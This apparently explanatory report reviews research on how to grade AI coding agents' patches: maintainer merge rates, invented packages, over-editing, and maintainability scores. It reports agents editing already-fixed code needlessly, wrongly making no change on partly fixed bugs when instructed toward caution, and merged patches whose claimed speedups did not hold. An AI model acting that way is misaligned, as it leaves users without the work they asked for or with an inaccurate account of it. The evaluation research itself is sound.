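Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after a reviewer comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents couldn't produce mergeable work, and it expects better prompting would fix many of the quality problems. It also warns against treating the result as a comparison of models with people.

The maintainers worked without continuous integration, which automatically runs a project's tests and style checks on each new patch. METR told them the patches had passed an automated grader. It also removed stray debugging files and asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient than a real one. The study used small tasks from one benchmark, with reference fixes averaging about 17 changed lines, and only one agent set-up.

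The newest model in the study is Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so its absolute figures describe agents of mid-2024 to late 2025. The trend in the gap between test scores and merge rates over that period is much less clear than its size. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5), which METR calls weak evidence. When GPT-5 was excluded because it did not lead the field at its release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). For scikit-learn alone, merge rates rose faster than test scores.

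Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes further and argues that merge rates did not improve at all during 2025. It compared three ways of predicting each model's merge rate from those of the other models. A flat line had the smallest error (0.0100), followed by a single step upwards (0.0117) and METR's rising line (0.0129). But with only five models, a flat line can have the smallest error because there is too little data to fit anything better, so this result is not evidence that merge rates stayed the same. The post's other claim, that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for later models, is better supported.

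### Fifty minutes or eight

METR also converted its results to time horizons. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. SWE-bench Verified estimates each task's length as a range, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and METR used the range's geometric mean, 30 minutes in this example. It then fitted a curve of success against the logarithm of task length and read off where the curve crossed 50%. It did this once with the test results and once with the maintainers' decisions.

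| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude 4 Opus | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, METR describes the difference as roughly sevenfold; the rounded figures give about six. (One chart in the appendix labels the average difference as 27.5 hours, but the figures for the individual models show that this should be minutes.)

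The ratio is much larger than the difference in success rates because success declines slowly as tasks get longer, so a moderate drop at every length moves the 50% point a long way. Most of the tasks also fall within a narrow range of lengths, so METR had to extend the success curves beyond its data.

The maintainers' horizon may also be too short because METR doesn't mention adjusting it for the reference fixes. If METR made no adjustment, a model had to get 50% of its patches accepted by reviewers who accepted only 68% of human ones. The comparison is good evidence that the horizon is much longer when measured by tests than by maintainers' decisions, but neither the 50-minute nor the 8-minute figure is dependable on its own.

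The Decoder reports that Joel Becker, one of the study's researchers, has argued that such gaps matter less than they seem, because if AI capabilities double every three to six months, agents will soon make up even a tenfold shortfall. This holds only if agents get better at producing mergeable work about as fast as their test scores improve. METR's data are too imprecise to show whether they do, since the 95% interval for the difference in doubling times runs from −158 months to 2 months.

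### Harder tasks, and the work left over

In an earlier, smaller study, *Research Update* (August 2025), METR examined more closely what passing patches lack. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average, and the human patches averaged over 500 changed lines.

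The agent passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff, not the maintainers, reviewed one run for each of 15 tasks and judged that none of the patches could be merged as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of the four had missing or substandard documentation, and three broke formatting, style or type rules, although the agent had been instructed to run the project's style checks. Two had other quality problems, and one still had a fault in its core functionality.

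One of the four shows how ordinary these faults are. The task was to add a function that splits a string without breaking up characters such as emoji, which a computer may store as several units. The agent's version passed all 26 tests, and METR judged it functionally equivalent to the human one. But it was longer, checked its input types unnecessarily, and counted characters with new code although the project already had a function for that. The patch also lacked proper tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix it.

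The average for the four passing patches was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the tasks. METR calls these estimates very rough. If they are about right, a patch that no maintainer would merge could still save its user time, provided that reading it and finding its faults didn't take up the time saved. A "not mergeable" verdict doesn't distinguish such a patch from a useless one.

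Four patches are too few to give a reliable rate. The two studies also used different standards, since missing tests counted against the agent in 2025 but not in 2026. Still, the August 2025 result suggests that agents would have done worse in the 2026 review if the maintainers had applied their usual rule about tests.

### Real merges are a noisier measure

METR arranged its reviews for research, but agents also submit large numbers of pull requests to public projects. Studies of these pull requests show why it is risky to use the share that gets merged as a ready-made measure of quality.

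Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, started with 11,048 agent pull requests that projects had either merged or closed without merging. They excluded those with no human comments and inspected a sample of 717 by hand. Of the 353 rejections in the sample, 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were related to workflow: someone had already made the same change, the pull request had gone stale, or it was only a trial. The remaining 33.1% had no recorded reason.

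A maintainer who closes a pull request without giving a reason may well have seen that the code was bad, so we can't conclude that agents were blameless in two-thirds of the rejections. Among the rejections with a visible reason, the agent was at fault in slightly more than half.

Counting every merged pull request as an agent's unaided success can also give the agent credit for a reviewer's work. Peralta and colleagues inspected 364 merged pull requests and found that in 15.4% of them, a reviewer had either asked for changes that the agent then made or corrected the code personally.

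*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 agent patches meant to make software faster. These patches are a good test of merging because anyone can check the claimed speedup by running the old and new code. Projects merged 57% of the patches they had decided on. The strongest predictor of a merge was the share of earlier agent pull requests the project had merged. Projects that had merged at most 40% of them accepted 33% of the new patches, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. The researchers found no link between acceptance and the tests or measurements that came with a patch.

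The person who merged the patch was often the one who had set the agent to work. In 209 cases, that person merged it within an hour, almost always without a written comment. The owner of one audio library took four minutes to merge a patch that was supposed to cache some computed data. The new code checks the cache but never writes to it, so the program repeats the computation every time.

Qi, Li and colleagues ran 30 merged patches against the code they had replaced to test whether they delivered the claimed improvements. Eighteen did, three gave a smaller speed-up than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour in ways that their descriptions didn't mention. One replaced a simple search with a faster method that missed some entries, and the project had to repair it later. The researchers chose patches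 that they could build and time, so 9 in 30 is not an estimate for merged patches in general, but the results show that a patch can be merged without anyone checking its claimed improvement.

Whether maintainers merge a patch can depend as much on who submits it as on what it contains. In the project crewAI, the agent Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated some text. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed its pull request after eight days of inactivity. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

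Pooling many projects and agents can reverse a pattern. In *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026), agent pull requests with strong test checks were merged less often than those with weak checks, 59.7% against 72.6%. The pull requests with strong checks were also much larger and went to more popular projects, which may explain the gap. Among Claude Code's pull requests, those with strong checks were merged more often, 62% against 52%, and the difference was in the same direction for Copilot.

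Code quality still seems to affect real merge decisions when the project and the agent are held constant. Qi, Li and colleagues paired 40 merged patches with 40 rejected ones, matching each pair by project and agent, and asked a language model which patch it would merge. Without being told the outcomes, the model chose the merged patch in 33 pairs, often because the other patch added machinery that the problem didn't need. The model may have seen some of these public pull requests in training, which would inflate the figure.

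### What a merge decision measures

A merge decision shows that one person in one project was willing to accept a patch as it stood. How well it reflects the patch's quality depends on what that person examined and what else influenced them. METR's design removes several of those other influences, because its reviewers didn't know who had written a patch, had to read it and had to give a reason. Its merge rates are therefore a better guide to quality than merge rates collected from GitHub, though they cover only 95 tasks. Graders who want to use maintainers this way should copy the blinding and the reference fixes, and should also have two maintainers review some of the same patches to measure their disagreement directly.

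Even a careful review is limited by what the reader notices. In the invoice example, a maintainer would probably see the new package in patch B and the 80 copied lines in patch D, because both appear in the changes. Patch C is missing a check, and a reviewer who isn't thinking about strangers' invoices could easily accept it. Reading a patch is also poor evidence that it is faster or handles unusual inputs correctly, so someone needs to run the code to test those claims.

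It is also hard to tell from an accept-or-reject verdict what needs fixing. A patch that needs 15 minutes of tidying and a patch that doesn't work both count as rejections. Grading on separate criteria distinguishes the two. FrontierCode, a benchmark covered later with review rubrics, bases its criteria on maintainers' standards.

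## How can a grader spot unnecessary dependencies and edits?

A grader can detect a new package by comparing two versions of a file. Deciding whether the project needed that package takes more work, because someone has to look for alternatives and weigh them. The main automatic method for finding unneeded edits is to remove one piece of a patch at a time and rerun the tests. It finds real waste but can also mark an untested security check as waste.

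### What a package costs

A dependency saves work because somebody else has already written the code, but the project's maintainers then have to keep up with the package's updates, comply with its licence and include it in every build. They also have to trust the publisher, because an attacker who takes over the publisher's account can put hostile code into every project that installs the next update.

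Adding one package usually installs others too. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) cites a measurement across ten package ecosystems in which one declared package pulled in a median of eight to ten more. It also cites a study in which 81% of projects kept outdated dependencies, even after security warnings.

The hidden tests check only what patch B does, so they miss all of these problems, and the updates and security warnings come after the tests have run.

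### How often agents add packages

Two studies of AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests, differ on how often agents add packages. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests in four languages. Only 1.3% of them added packages, 2,128 in total, mostly for testing and development tools. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests and found 53,277 dependency changes, 45% of which (about 24,000) it classed as additions.

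The extra pull requests are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference, so the two teams probably counted different things. Twist and Zhang found new packages in just nine of 7,480 TypeScript pull requests, so few that their program may have missed some.

Neither study shows how many of the added packages were unnecessary. Singla and colleagues say the data can't show whether the repository already had an equivalent. They found that agents chose versions with known security holes slightly more often than people did (2.46% of added or updated packages against 1.64%), though the agents and people may have been working on different kinds of task. A safer version was available in 87% of the agents' cases.

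Some indirect evidence suggests that many package choices are optional. Vangala and Malik (2026), in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, gave three coding agents the same 50 programming tasks in four languages. The agents' sets of packages overlapped by as little as 7%. However, the agents were starting new projects, so they had no existing code to reuse. There is still little evidence on unnecessary packages in patches.

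### Packages that don't exist

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five recent models and checked every package they named against the live registries, the public catalogues developers install from. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions referred to invented packages. The five models had 104 invented names in common.

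An attacker can register a package name that a model invented and wait for someone to install it, a practice called slopsquatting. Churilov found that about 1% of the invented names had been registered within six months, at least one of them with malware. A grader should therefore check when a package first appeared as well as whether it exists.

These rates come from models answering questions, not from agents working in a repository. An agent that tries to install a package that doesn't exist gets an error and can correct itself, so the rate in finished patches may be lower.

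The check can wrongly fail an agent. Python programmers install the image library OpenCV as `opencv-python` but import it as `cv2`, so a grader that looks up `cv2` in the registry may wrongly conclude that the agent invented a package. Earlier versions of Churilov's study made this mistake, and correcting it, along with some smaller errors, lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) translate import names into package names before checking that each package exists, then use a classifier to look for suspicious signs in its name and registry record.

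### A procedure for checking dependencies

The table shows a five-step check of patch B. A deterministic step follows a fixed rule and gives the same result each time. The package details are invented.

| Step | Type | Result for patch B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the manifest and lock file before and after the patch | Deterministic | One new PDF package, which brings seven others |
| 2. Check that the package exists, when it appeared, whether it has known security holes and whether anyone maintains it | Deterministic, except for deciding what counts as maintained | Four years old, updated last month, no known holes |
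| 3. Find where the project imports it | Mostly deterministic | Only in the new invoice handler |
| 4. Look for an equivalent in the standard library, the existing dependencies and the repository's own helpers | Judgment, helped by search | The existing PDF helper does the same job |
| 5. If there is an equivalent, require a reason for the new package | Judgment | The patch gives none |

The manifest lists a project's direct dependencies, and the lock file records the exact version of every package installed. The first step needs both, because the manifest alone would show only one of the eight new packages.

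In the second step, the grader should use the security warnings that were public when the agent did the task, since the agent couldn't have known about later ones. It can also check whether the agent chose an old version. *YUL* (2026) describes a set of 60 tasks for measuring this that records the latest release of each package. If the registry doesn't respond, the grader should record the result as unknown and try again instead of failing the patch.

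The third step can miss legitimate uses because developers run some packages, such as code formatters, from the command line and never import them. Vangala and Malik instead record which package files a program opens while it runs. This method misses packages that the program needs only in other situations, as well as libraries that a C++ compiler builds directly into the program.

The fourth step is the hardest to automate, but a benchmark's reference fix can help. If the reference fix added no package, the task was possible without one. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) goes further by checking whether the agent's code calls the same existing functions as the reference solution. If the reference fix for the invoice task called the PDF helper, this check would show that patch B doesn't.

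An existing equivalent isn't always good enough. If the helper can't print customers' names in Chinese, for example, that would be a sound reason to add a package. A rule against all new packages would also encourage agents to write code they should leave to specialists. Singla and colleagues argue that when the task is to verify a cryptographic signature, a trusted package should pass and home-made cryptography should fail. They propose a benchmark with pairs of tasks that differ only in whether a suitable package is already present, to test whether an agent can tell the two situations apart. They have not yet published results.

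### Removing one block at a time

To find unneeded edits, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, take a patch that has passed its tests and check which parts it can do without:

1. They replay the agent's recorded edits and confirm that the result matches the submitted patch.
2. They split the patch into units. A unit is a block of neighbouring changed lines in one file, and a new or deleted file counts as one unit.
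3. They trace each unit to the step at which the agent last changed it. Fixed rules and a language model label the purpose of that step, such as exploring the problem or writing the fix.
4. They restore one unit to its original state, leave the rest of the patch in place and rerun the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. If the tests still pass, they label the unit unneeded.
5. They repeat this for every unit and calculate the share that is needed.

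In their example, a function that reads dates should return nothing when given an empty string, but it raises an error. A patch fixes this, but also adds a type check and a debugging message and renames a variable. Of these four changes, only the fix is needed, because undoing any of the others doesn't make a test fail.

The researchers applied this method to 7,660 passing patches by 18 models, all using GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. Of these, 6,728 were for SWE-bench Verified and 932 were for DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 longer tasks in five languages. They graded the developers' own patches the same way.

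On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer overall, but only 0.86 times as many lines of program code. The researchers define "extra edits" as unneeded units plus all changes to test files, which the benchmark resets before grading. Of these, 61% were tests, 21% code, 13% documentation and 5% comments or formatting.

The added tests were often useful. When the researchers planted 1,962 small faults in the patched code, the agents' tests caught 68% of them and the benchmark's tests caught 77%. The agents' tests also caught some faults that the benchmark's tests missed. A grader that penalises long patches would therefore discourage agents from writing useful tests, and METR's reviewers criticised agents for leaving tests out.

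On average, 11% of the code units in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 14% for developers. Pooling all the patches raises the agents' figure to about 26%, because large patches contain more unneeded units. Eleven of the 18 models left less unneeded code than developers, and three Gemini Flash models left more. On DeepSWE, the averages were about 20% for agents and 21% for developers.

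Of the 3,987 unneeded code units on SWE-bench Verified, agents wrote 83% while constructing the fix, 11% while revising it, and only 4% (154 units) while exploring or debugging. A grader that searches only for forgotten print statements would therefore miss nearly all of the unneeded code.

### Why an untested check looks unneeded

Suppose patch A places its ownership check in the function that loads an invoice, away from the rest of its changes. Neither hidden test requests another customer's invoice, so both still pass when the check is removed, and the method labels the check unnecessary. A tool that deleted everything labeled unnecessary would turn patch A into patch C, which lets customers download each other's invoices.

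Goel and colleagues recognise the general problem, though they don't discuss authorization checks. They treat the share of unneeded code as an upper limit and report that 33% of all the developers' code units count as unneeded when judged by the tests alone. They also had a language model write short scripts that call the code in question, and ran each script on the full patch, on the patch without the unit and on the developer's version.

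Removing the agent's unit changed the program's behaviour in 89% of the 3,559 cases checked this way. In 35.5% of all cases, the developer's version behaved like the full patch, so the agent had written something the developer also wanted but the tests didn't cover. In 44.6%, the developer's version behaved like the patch without the unit, which suggests the agent had added something nobody asked for. In the remaining cases, removal made no difference or the evidence was unclear.

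When the researchers counted a unit as needed if it matched the developer's behaviour, the comparison reversed. The unneeded share fell to 7.5% for agents and 3% for developers. This second measure favours developers, because any developer unit that affects behaviour automatically matches the developer's version. So the study doesn't show whether agents or developers write more unneeded code.

The scripts would keep patch A's ownership check from being flagged as unnecessary only if the model included a request for another customer's invoice and the reference fix contained the same check. If the developer had forgotten the check, the agent's safer patch would appear to contain an unrequested change.

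### Automatic cleanup

The researchers also tested ways to remove unneeded code without using the benchmark's hidden fail-to-pass tests. They started from 6,724 of the SWE-bench Verified patches. In the table, whether code counts as "unneeded" depends on both the scripts and the tests.

| Method | Share of unneeded code removed | Share of removals that were unneeded | Patches that still passed |
|---|---|---|---|
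| The model reviews its own patch | 35.5% | 65.7% | 98.2% |
| Remove whatever the agent's own tests don't need | 66.5% | 39.6% | 86.6% |
| The same, but existing tests must also pass | 67.3% | 46.3% | 89.1% |

The comparison is only approximate. Self-review covered 6,345 patches, while removal by testing worked on only 2,495, mainly because the others had no test command the researchers could run on its own. They also tried stopping each agent as soon as its own tests first passed, but this hardly helped because most of the unneeded code was already there.

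More than half of the code that the last method removed was needed. According to Goel and colleagues, most of these mistakes involved behaviour that neither the agent's tests nor the existing ones covered. The ownership check would be lost in the same way. The 89.1% may also be too high, because a patch that had lost an untested ownership check would still pass the benchmark's tests and count as a success.

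The researchers nevertheless recommend stripping training examples of code that the tests don't need. If the tests don't cover permissions, this could teach a model to leave out permission checks. It is safer to have a reviewer ask what input would make each flagged block necessary and add a test for that input.

The method also misses some of the waste that matters most to maintainers. It shows whether a patch breaks without a block, but not whether there was a better way to write it. Patch D's 80 copied lines do real work, so removing them breaks the download and the method labels them needed. Patch B's call to the new package passes for the same reason. The entry in its manifest doesn't affect the code score either, because the researchers put such files in other categories. (Their rules class any file ending in `.txt` as documentation, which would include Python's `requirements.txt`.)

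### Tasks that need no edit

An unnecessary edit is easier to identify when the code is already correct. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, 2026) took 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks and applied the reference fix before the agent started. The agent received the original bug report, as might happen when someone else has fixed a bug but left the report open. The correct response was to leave the code unchanged, although the agent could edit tests and documentation.

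The five models made needless code changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Some agents never tried to reproduce the bug, and others found that it was already fixed but changed the code anyway. Many of these patches would pass the ordinary tests, but a grader for this benchmark only has to check whether the code has changed.

When told that it could either fix the bug or leave the code alone, GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 88.5% of cases, up from 60.5% without that instruction. Telling it only to reproduce the bug first lowered the figure to 47.5%.

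The same instruction made agents too cautious when a bug was only partly fixed. On 150 such tasks, GPT-5.4 mini wrongly made no change in 93.6% of cases, up from 77.3%. A benchmark of this kind therefore needs both partly and fully fixed bugs, because an agent that never edited anything would get a perfect score if every bug were already fully fixed.

### Setting limits in advance

Another approach is to list, before the agent starts, the files it may change. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (Eun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this list a boundary contract. The contract also lists the files the agent should only read, those the task is expected to involve and those that must stay unchanged. A grader can then automatically compare the changed files with the contract.

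In a pilot with 40 tasks from one company's software, a contract reduced unnecessary file edits from 56 to 22 and raised the number of patches that met all the researchers' criteria from 9 to 18. But the contract also helped the agent find the right files, which may explain part of the improvement. The researchers ran each task only once per condition and judged the patches without running the project's full test suite. Some patches failed because the contract was too narrow.

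A narrow limit can also rule out the better patch. Suppose an agent avoids patch D's duplication by moving the 80 lines into a shared function that both the old code and the new handler call. A check based on a list of files might reject this patch because it edits code outside the task description. Removal by testing would bring the duplication back, because every test would still pass if the tool restored the old code's own 80 lines, and the tool would therefore label that edit unneeded.

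When an edit falls outside the expected files, the reviewer should therefore check whether the new feature justifies it rather than reject it automatically. Avoiding duplicate code that the feature would otherwise create is a good reason for an edit, whereas renaming unrelated variables has nothing to do with the task. Some projects would still want the refactoring in a separate pull request, so the answer depends partly on the project's rules. FrontierCode's rubrics include a scope criterion for this, and a later section covers ways to measure duplication.

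## How can maintainability be measured?

Maintainability is how easily developers can change a program later. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) uses the definition in the international standard ISO 25010, which is how effectively and efficiently people can modify a system to improve it, correct it or adapt it. For a grader, this means how much effort the next change will take and how likely it is to introduce a bug.

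A patch is graded before anyone has made the next change to the code. A grader can measure features that developers associate with code that is hard to change, check for a particular shortcut that the task makes tempting, or assign a follow-up task and assess how well it goes. Researchers have tried all three on agents' code and found that agents often repeat code and concentrate new logic in a few large functions. There is much less evidence that these habits make later work slower or buggier.

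### Measuring the code itself

The usual static measures are size, duplication, complexity and linter warnings. Size is the number of lines of code. A clone detector measures duplication by finding blocks of code that are identical or nearly so. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly one plus the number of branch points. A linter flags patterns its rules list as bad practice, such as an unused variable.

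Some products combine several measures. CodeScene, for example, scores each file's "Code Health" from 1 to 10 and deducts marks for more than 25 kinds of "code smell", meaning code that works but probably needs restructuring.

Sun and colleagues used Code Health and CodeQL to see whether newer models write better patches as well as more patches that pass the tests. CodeQL checks a repository against rules for security, reliability and maintainability. The researchers ran four models on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, and kept only the patches that passed the tests. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 133 tasks, and the older Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 108. DeepSeek V3.2 also resolved 133, and the older DeepSeek R1 resolved 79.

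For each patch, they counted the CodeQL warnings it added minus those it removed, and recorded the worst change in Code Health among the files it touched. They then compared the two models in each family on the tasks both had resolved, 71 for Claude and 56 for DeepSeek. The median difference was zero on both measures in both families, and no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

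The newer models may still be better despite this result. In 66 of the 71 Claude pairs, the two patches had the same net number of CodeQL warnings. With only five pairs differing, the test could not have reached significance even if all five had favoured Opus 4.6. The patches were also tiny, with medians between 3 and 6.5 changed lines, so the tools had little to measure. Depending on the model, 72% to 94% of patches left the score unchanged.

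A more serious problem is that a grader would reject half the reference fixes, which the projects' own maintainers had merged, if it rejected every patch that added more CodeQL warnings than it removed. Warnings rose in 50.5% of these human fixes, compared with 5% to 15% of the models' patches. By Code Health, the human fixes and the models' patches were about equally likely to make the code worse.

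Warnings also tend to increase with patch size. For three of the four models, patches that changed more lines lowered Code Health more often (correlations of 0.30 to 0.48). A strict limit on warnings therefore partly limits size, and would penalize a patch that is large because its task is large.

### Checks written for one task

A general tool applies the same rules to every project, so it can't detect whether a patch ignored a helper that a particular project provides. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses checks written for each project. It contains 21 small C++ projects, called probes, each with a change request that an agent can satisfy either by following the project's structure or by taking a shortcut. A patch must pass hidden functional tests, which check that the new code works, and a hidden structural check, which looks for the shortcut.

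Each probe targets one of nine maintenance pressures. The table shows the share of attempts that passed across 23 configurations of models from four families. Some configurations worked as agents, and others answered directly.

| Pressure | What a good patch does | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| State ownership and lifecycle | Gives each piece of changing data one clear owner | 59% |
| Change locality | Keeps a small change in one place | 48% |
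| Side-effect isolation | Keeps logging and file access out of the core logic | 48% |
| Testability and determinism | Lets a test control the clock and random numbers | 45% |
| Extension structure | Adds behaviour without special cases in central code | 41% |
| Reuse | Uses what the repository already has | 32% |
| Interface discipline | Keeps interfaces narrow and implementations interchangeable | 26% |
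| Responsibility decomposition | Keeps separate jobs in separate components | 15% |
| Dependency control | Avoids needless links between the project's own modules | 4% |

In one probe, the agent has to write a function called `add`. The function must work for whole numbers in the first request, two kinds of decimal number in the second, and very large whole numbers in the third. Seventeen of the 23 configurations wrote a separate definition for each type, a technique called overloading. Their code passed every functional test but failed the structural check, which requires one generic definition (a template in C++) and allows at most one definition for a specific type. With a template, a developer who later needs another numeric type writes no new code.

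Some C++ programmers would defend the overloads because they restrict `add` to the intended types, whereas a simple template would also accept two strings and join them. The structural check enforces one reasonable design preference, and nobody measured whether the overloads made later changes harder.

Another probe tests for the mistake in patch B, which didn't use an existing helper. The project already has code that reads and validates search filters, and the task is to accept filters typed on one line, such as `status=open`. The structural check looks for signs of a second validator, including calls to `std::stoi`, a standard function that turns text into a number. None of the 23 configurations passed this probe.

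The average configuration passed 36.2% of the probes. The best two, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 working as agents, passed 12 of the 21. The success rate fell from 53.5% on probes with a single request to 20.6% on those with several, where each change builds on the code from the previous one.

These rates don't measure maintainability alone, because a patch also fails if it doesn't work or won't compile. The agents could read the project but not run or compile anything, which probably caused some of those failures. A better guide is the number of attempts that passed the functional tests and failed only the structural check. Zhu and colleagues report 64 of these out of 483 attempts. Another 175 passed both, so about 27% of the working solutions had the structural fault. But a table in the paper lists 32 attempts that failed only the structural check, not 64, which would lower the share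 to about 15%.

The sample is also small. Each pressure has only two or three probes, and each configuration attempted each probe once.

Structural checks can produce false fails for the same reason as narrow tests. One probe checks for a new interface with a name like `SortView` or `IHitSorting`, which the researchers justify by the naming pattern in the surrounding code. An agent could design a good interface and name it something else. The researchers tried each check on good solutions, shortcuts and near misses, but people with a particular solution in mind may not think of all the other good ones.

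### Making the agent extend its own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to build on their own earlier code. The current version has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints, with three to eight per problem. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives new requirements and the code it has written so far, but not its earlier conversation.

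One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. The first checkpoint covers text searches in Python files, and the second adds JavaScript and C++. The third adds searches by code structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout its first version will have to rework that logic at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

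The requirements specify only the program's inputs and required outputs. Agents never see the tests, and they choose the internal structure themselves. This is the main difference from benchmarks built on existing repositories, where human developers have already made most of the design decisions.

Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models in the Python version. None completed a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints, including the tests carried over from earlier checkpoints. Its rate was 28.1% without those older tests and 66.8% on the core tests, which cover behaviour that the requirements state or show directly. These solve rates do not measure maintainability, because agents could also fail by missing an edge case.

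For code quality, the benchmark uses two scores. The first, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. Each function *f* gets a mass based on its cyclomatic complexity, CC, and its number of source lines, SLOC:

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*)

Erosion = total mass of functions with CC above 10 ÷ total mass of all functions

The square root reduces the influence of length, so that branching counts for more. The second score, verbosity, is the share of lines that are wasteful or repeated:

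Verbosity = lines that a rule flags or that belong to a clone ÷ all lines

The paper uses 137 rules to detect wasteful patterns, such as a variable used only once. A line counts only once even if several rules flag it. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

Patch D shows how the scores work. Suppose the invoice service has 12 functions, and patches A and D each add a handler. All the numbers are invented.

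| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing import function | 12 | 64 | 12 × 8 = 96 |
| Existing function that patch D copies from | 8 | 81 | 8 × 9 = 72 |
| Ten small existing functions | 2 each | 16 each | 10 × 2 × 4 = 80 |
| New handler in patch A | 4 | 20 | 4 × 4.5 ≈ 18 |
| New handler in patch D | 11 | 100 | 11 × 10 = 110 |

Before either patch, only the import function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 96 ÷ 248 = 0.39. Patch A lowers it slightly, to 96 ÷ 266 = 0.36. Patch D raises it to (96 + 110) ÷ 358 = 0.58.

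If patch D's handler had one fewer branch, its complexity would be 10, below the cutoff. Erosion would then be 96 ÷ 348 = 0.28, better than patch A's score, because the copied code would count as extra simple code. Orlanski and colleagues reached the same general conclusions with cutoffs of 8, 10 and 12, but the cutoff can decide the result for a single small patch.

Verbosity separates the patches more reliably. Suppose the rules flag 20 of the original 305 lines, none of them in the copied block. Patch A leaves verbosity almost unchanged, at 20 ÷ 325 = 0.06. If both copies of the 80 lines count as clones, patch D raises it to (20 + 160) ÷ 405 = 0.44.

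### How agents' programs changed

Erosion rose between the first and last checkpoints in 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the `main` function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The function handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, when one shared helper would have been enough.

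The researchers calculated the same scores for 473 Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks, sampling up to 30 commits from each. Mean verbosity was 0.19 for the repositories and 0.44 for the agents' code. Mean erosion was 0.34 for the repositories and 0.68 for the agents' code. Per step, verbosity grew about seven times as fast in the agents' code as in the repositories, and erosion five times as fast.

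The difference in growth is hard to interpret because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small, new program, whereas a commit may change a tiny part of a large, old one. The older project's scores would therefore change more slowly even if the new code were of the same quality. The difference in levels is better evidence, although it compares new programs written to a specification with established projects of many kinds.

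A high score also doesn't prove neglect. The mature scientific libraries scikit-learn and SciPy have erosion scores of 0.41 and 0.44, above the human average. The machine-learning library Transformers has a verbosity score of 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, publishes a leaderboard called *SlopCode Bench* that includes newer models. The table shows a selection, with GPT-5.5 and the human repositories for comparison. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

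| Model and effort | Checkpoints with all tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 15.3% | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Human repositories, mean | not applicable | 0.34 | 0.19 |

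GPT-6 Astra passed 32 checkpoints where GPT-5.5 passed 29, so the best solve rate has hardly moved. Astra scores below the human average on verbosity but still well above it on erosion. GPT-6 Sol at medium effort has the second-highest solve rate on the leaderboard and the worst erosion, so a model that solves more checkpoints doesn't necessarily write cleaner code. Running Claude Opus 5.5 at higher effort lowered both its verbosity and its erosion, but cost about four times as much.

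The verbosity figures may be unreliable. Snorkel AI describes 341 patterns for wasteful code, not 137, and doesn't say which runs used which set. The leaderboard also reports that the rules flag 76% to 93% of lines. That can't be right under its own definitions, because verbosity includes every flagged line and the reported verbosity never exceeds 51%.

### Asking for cleaner code

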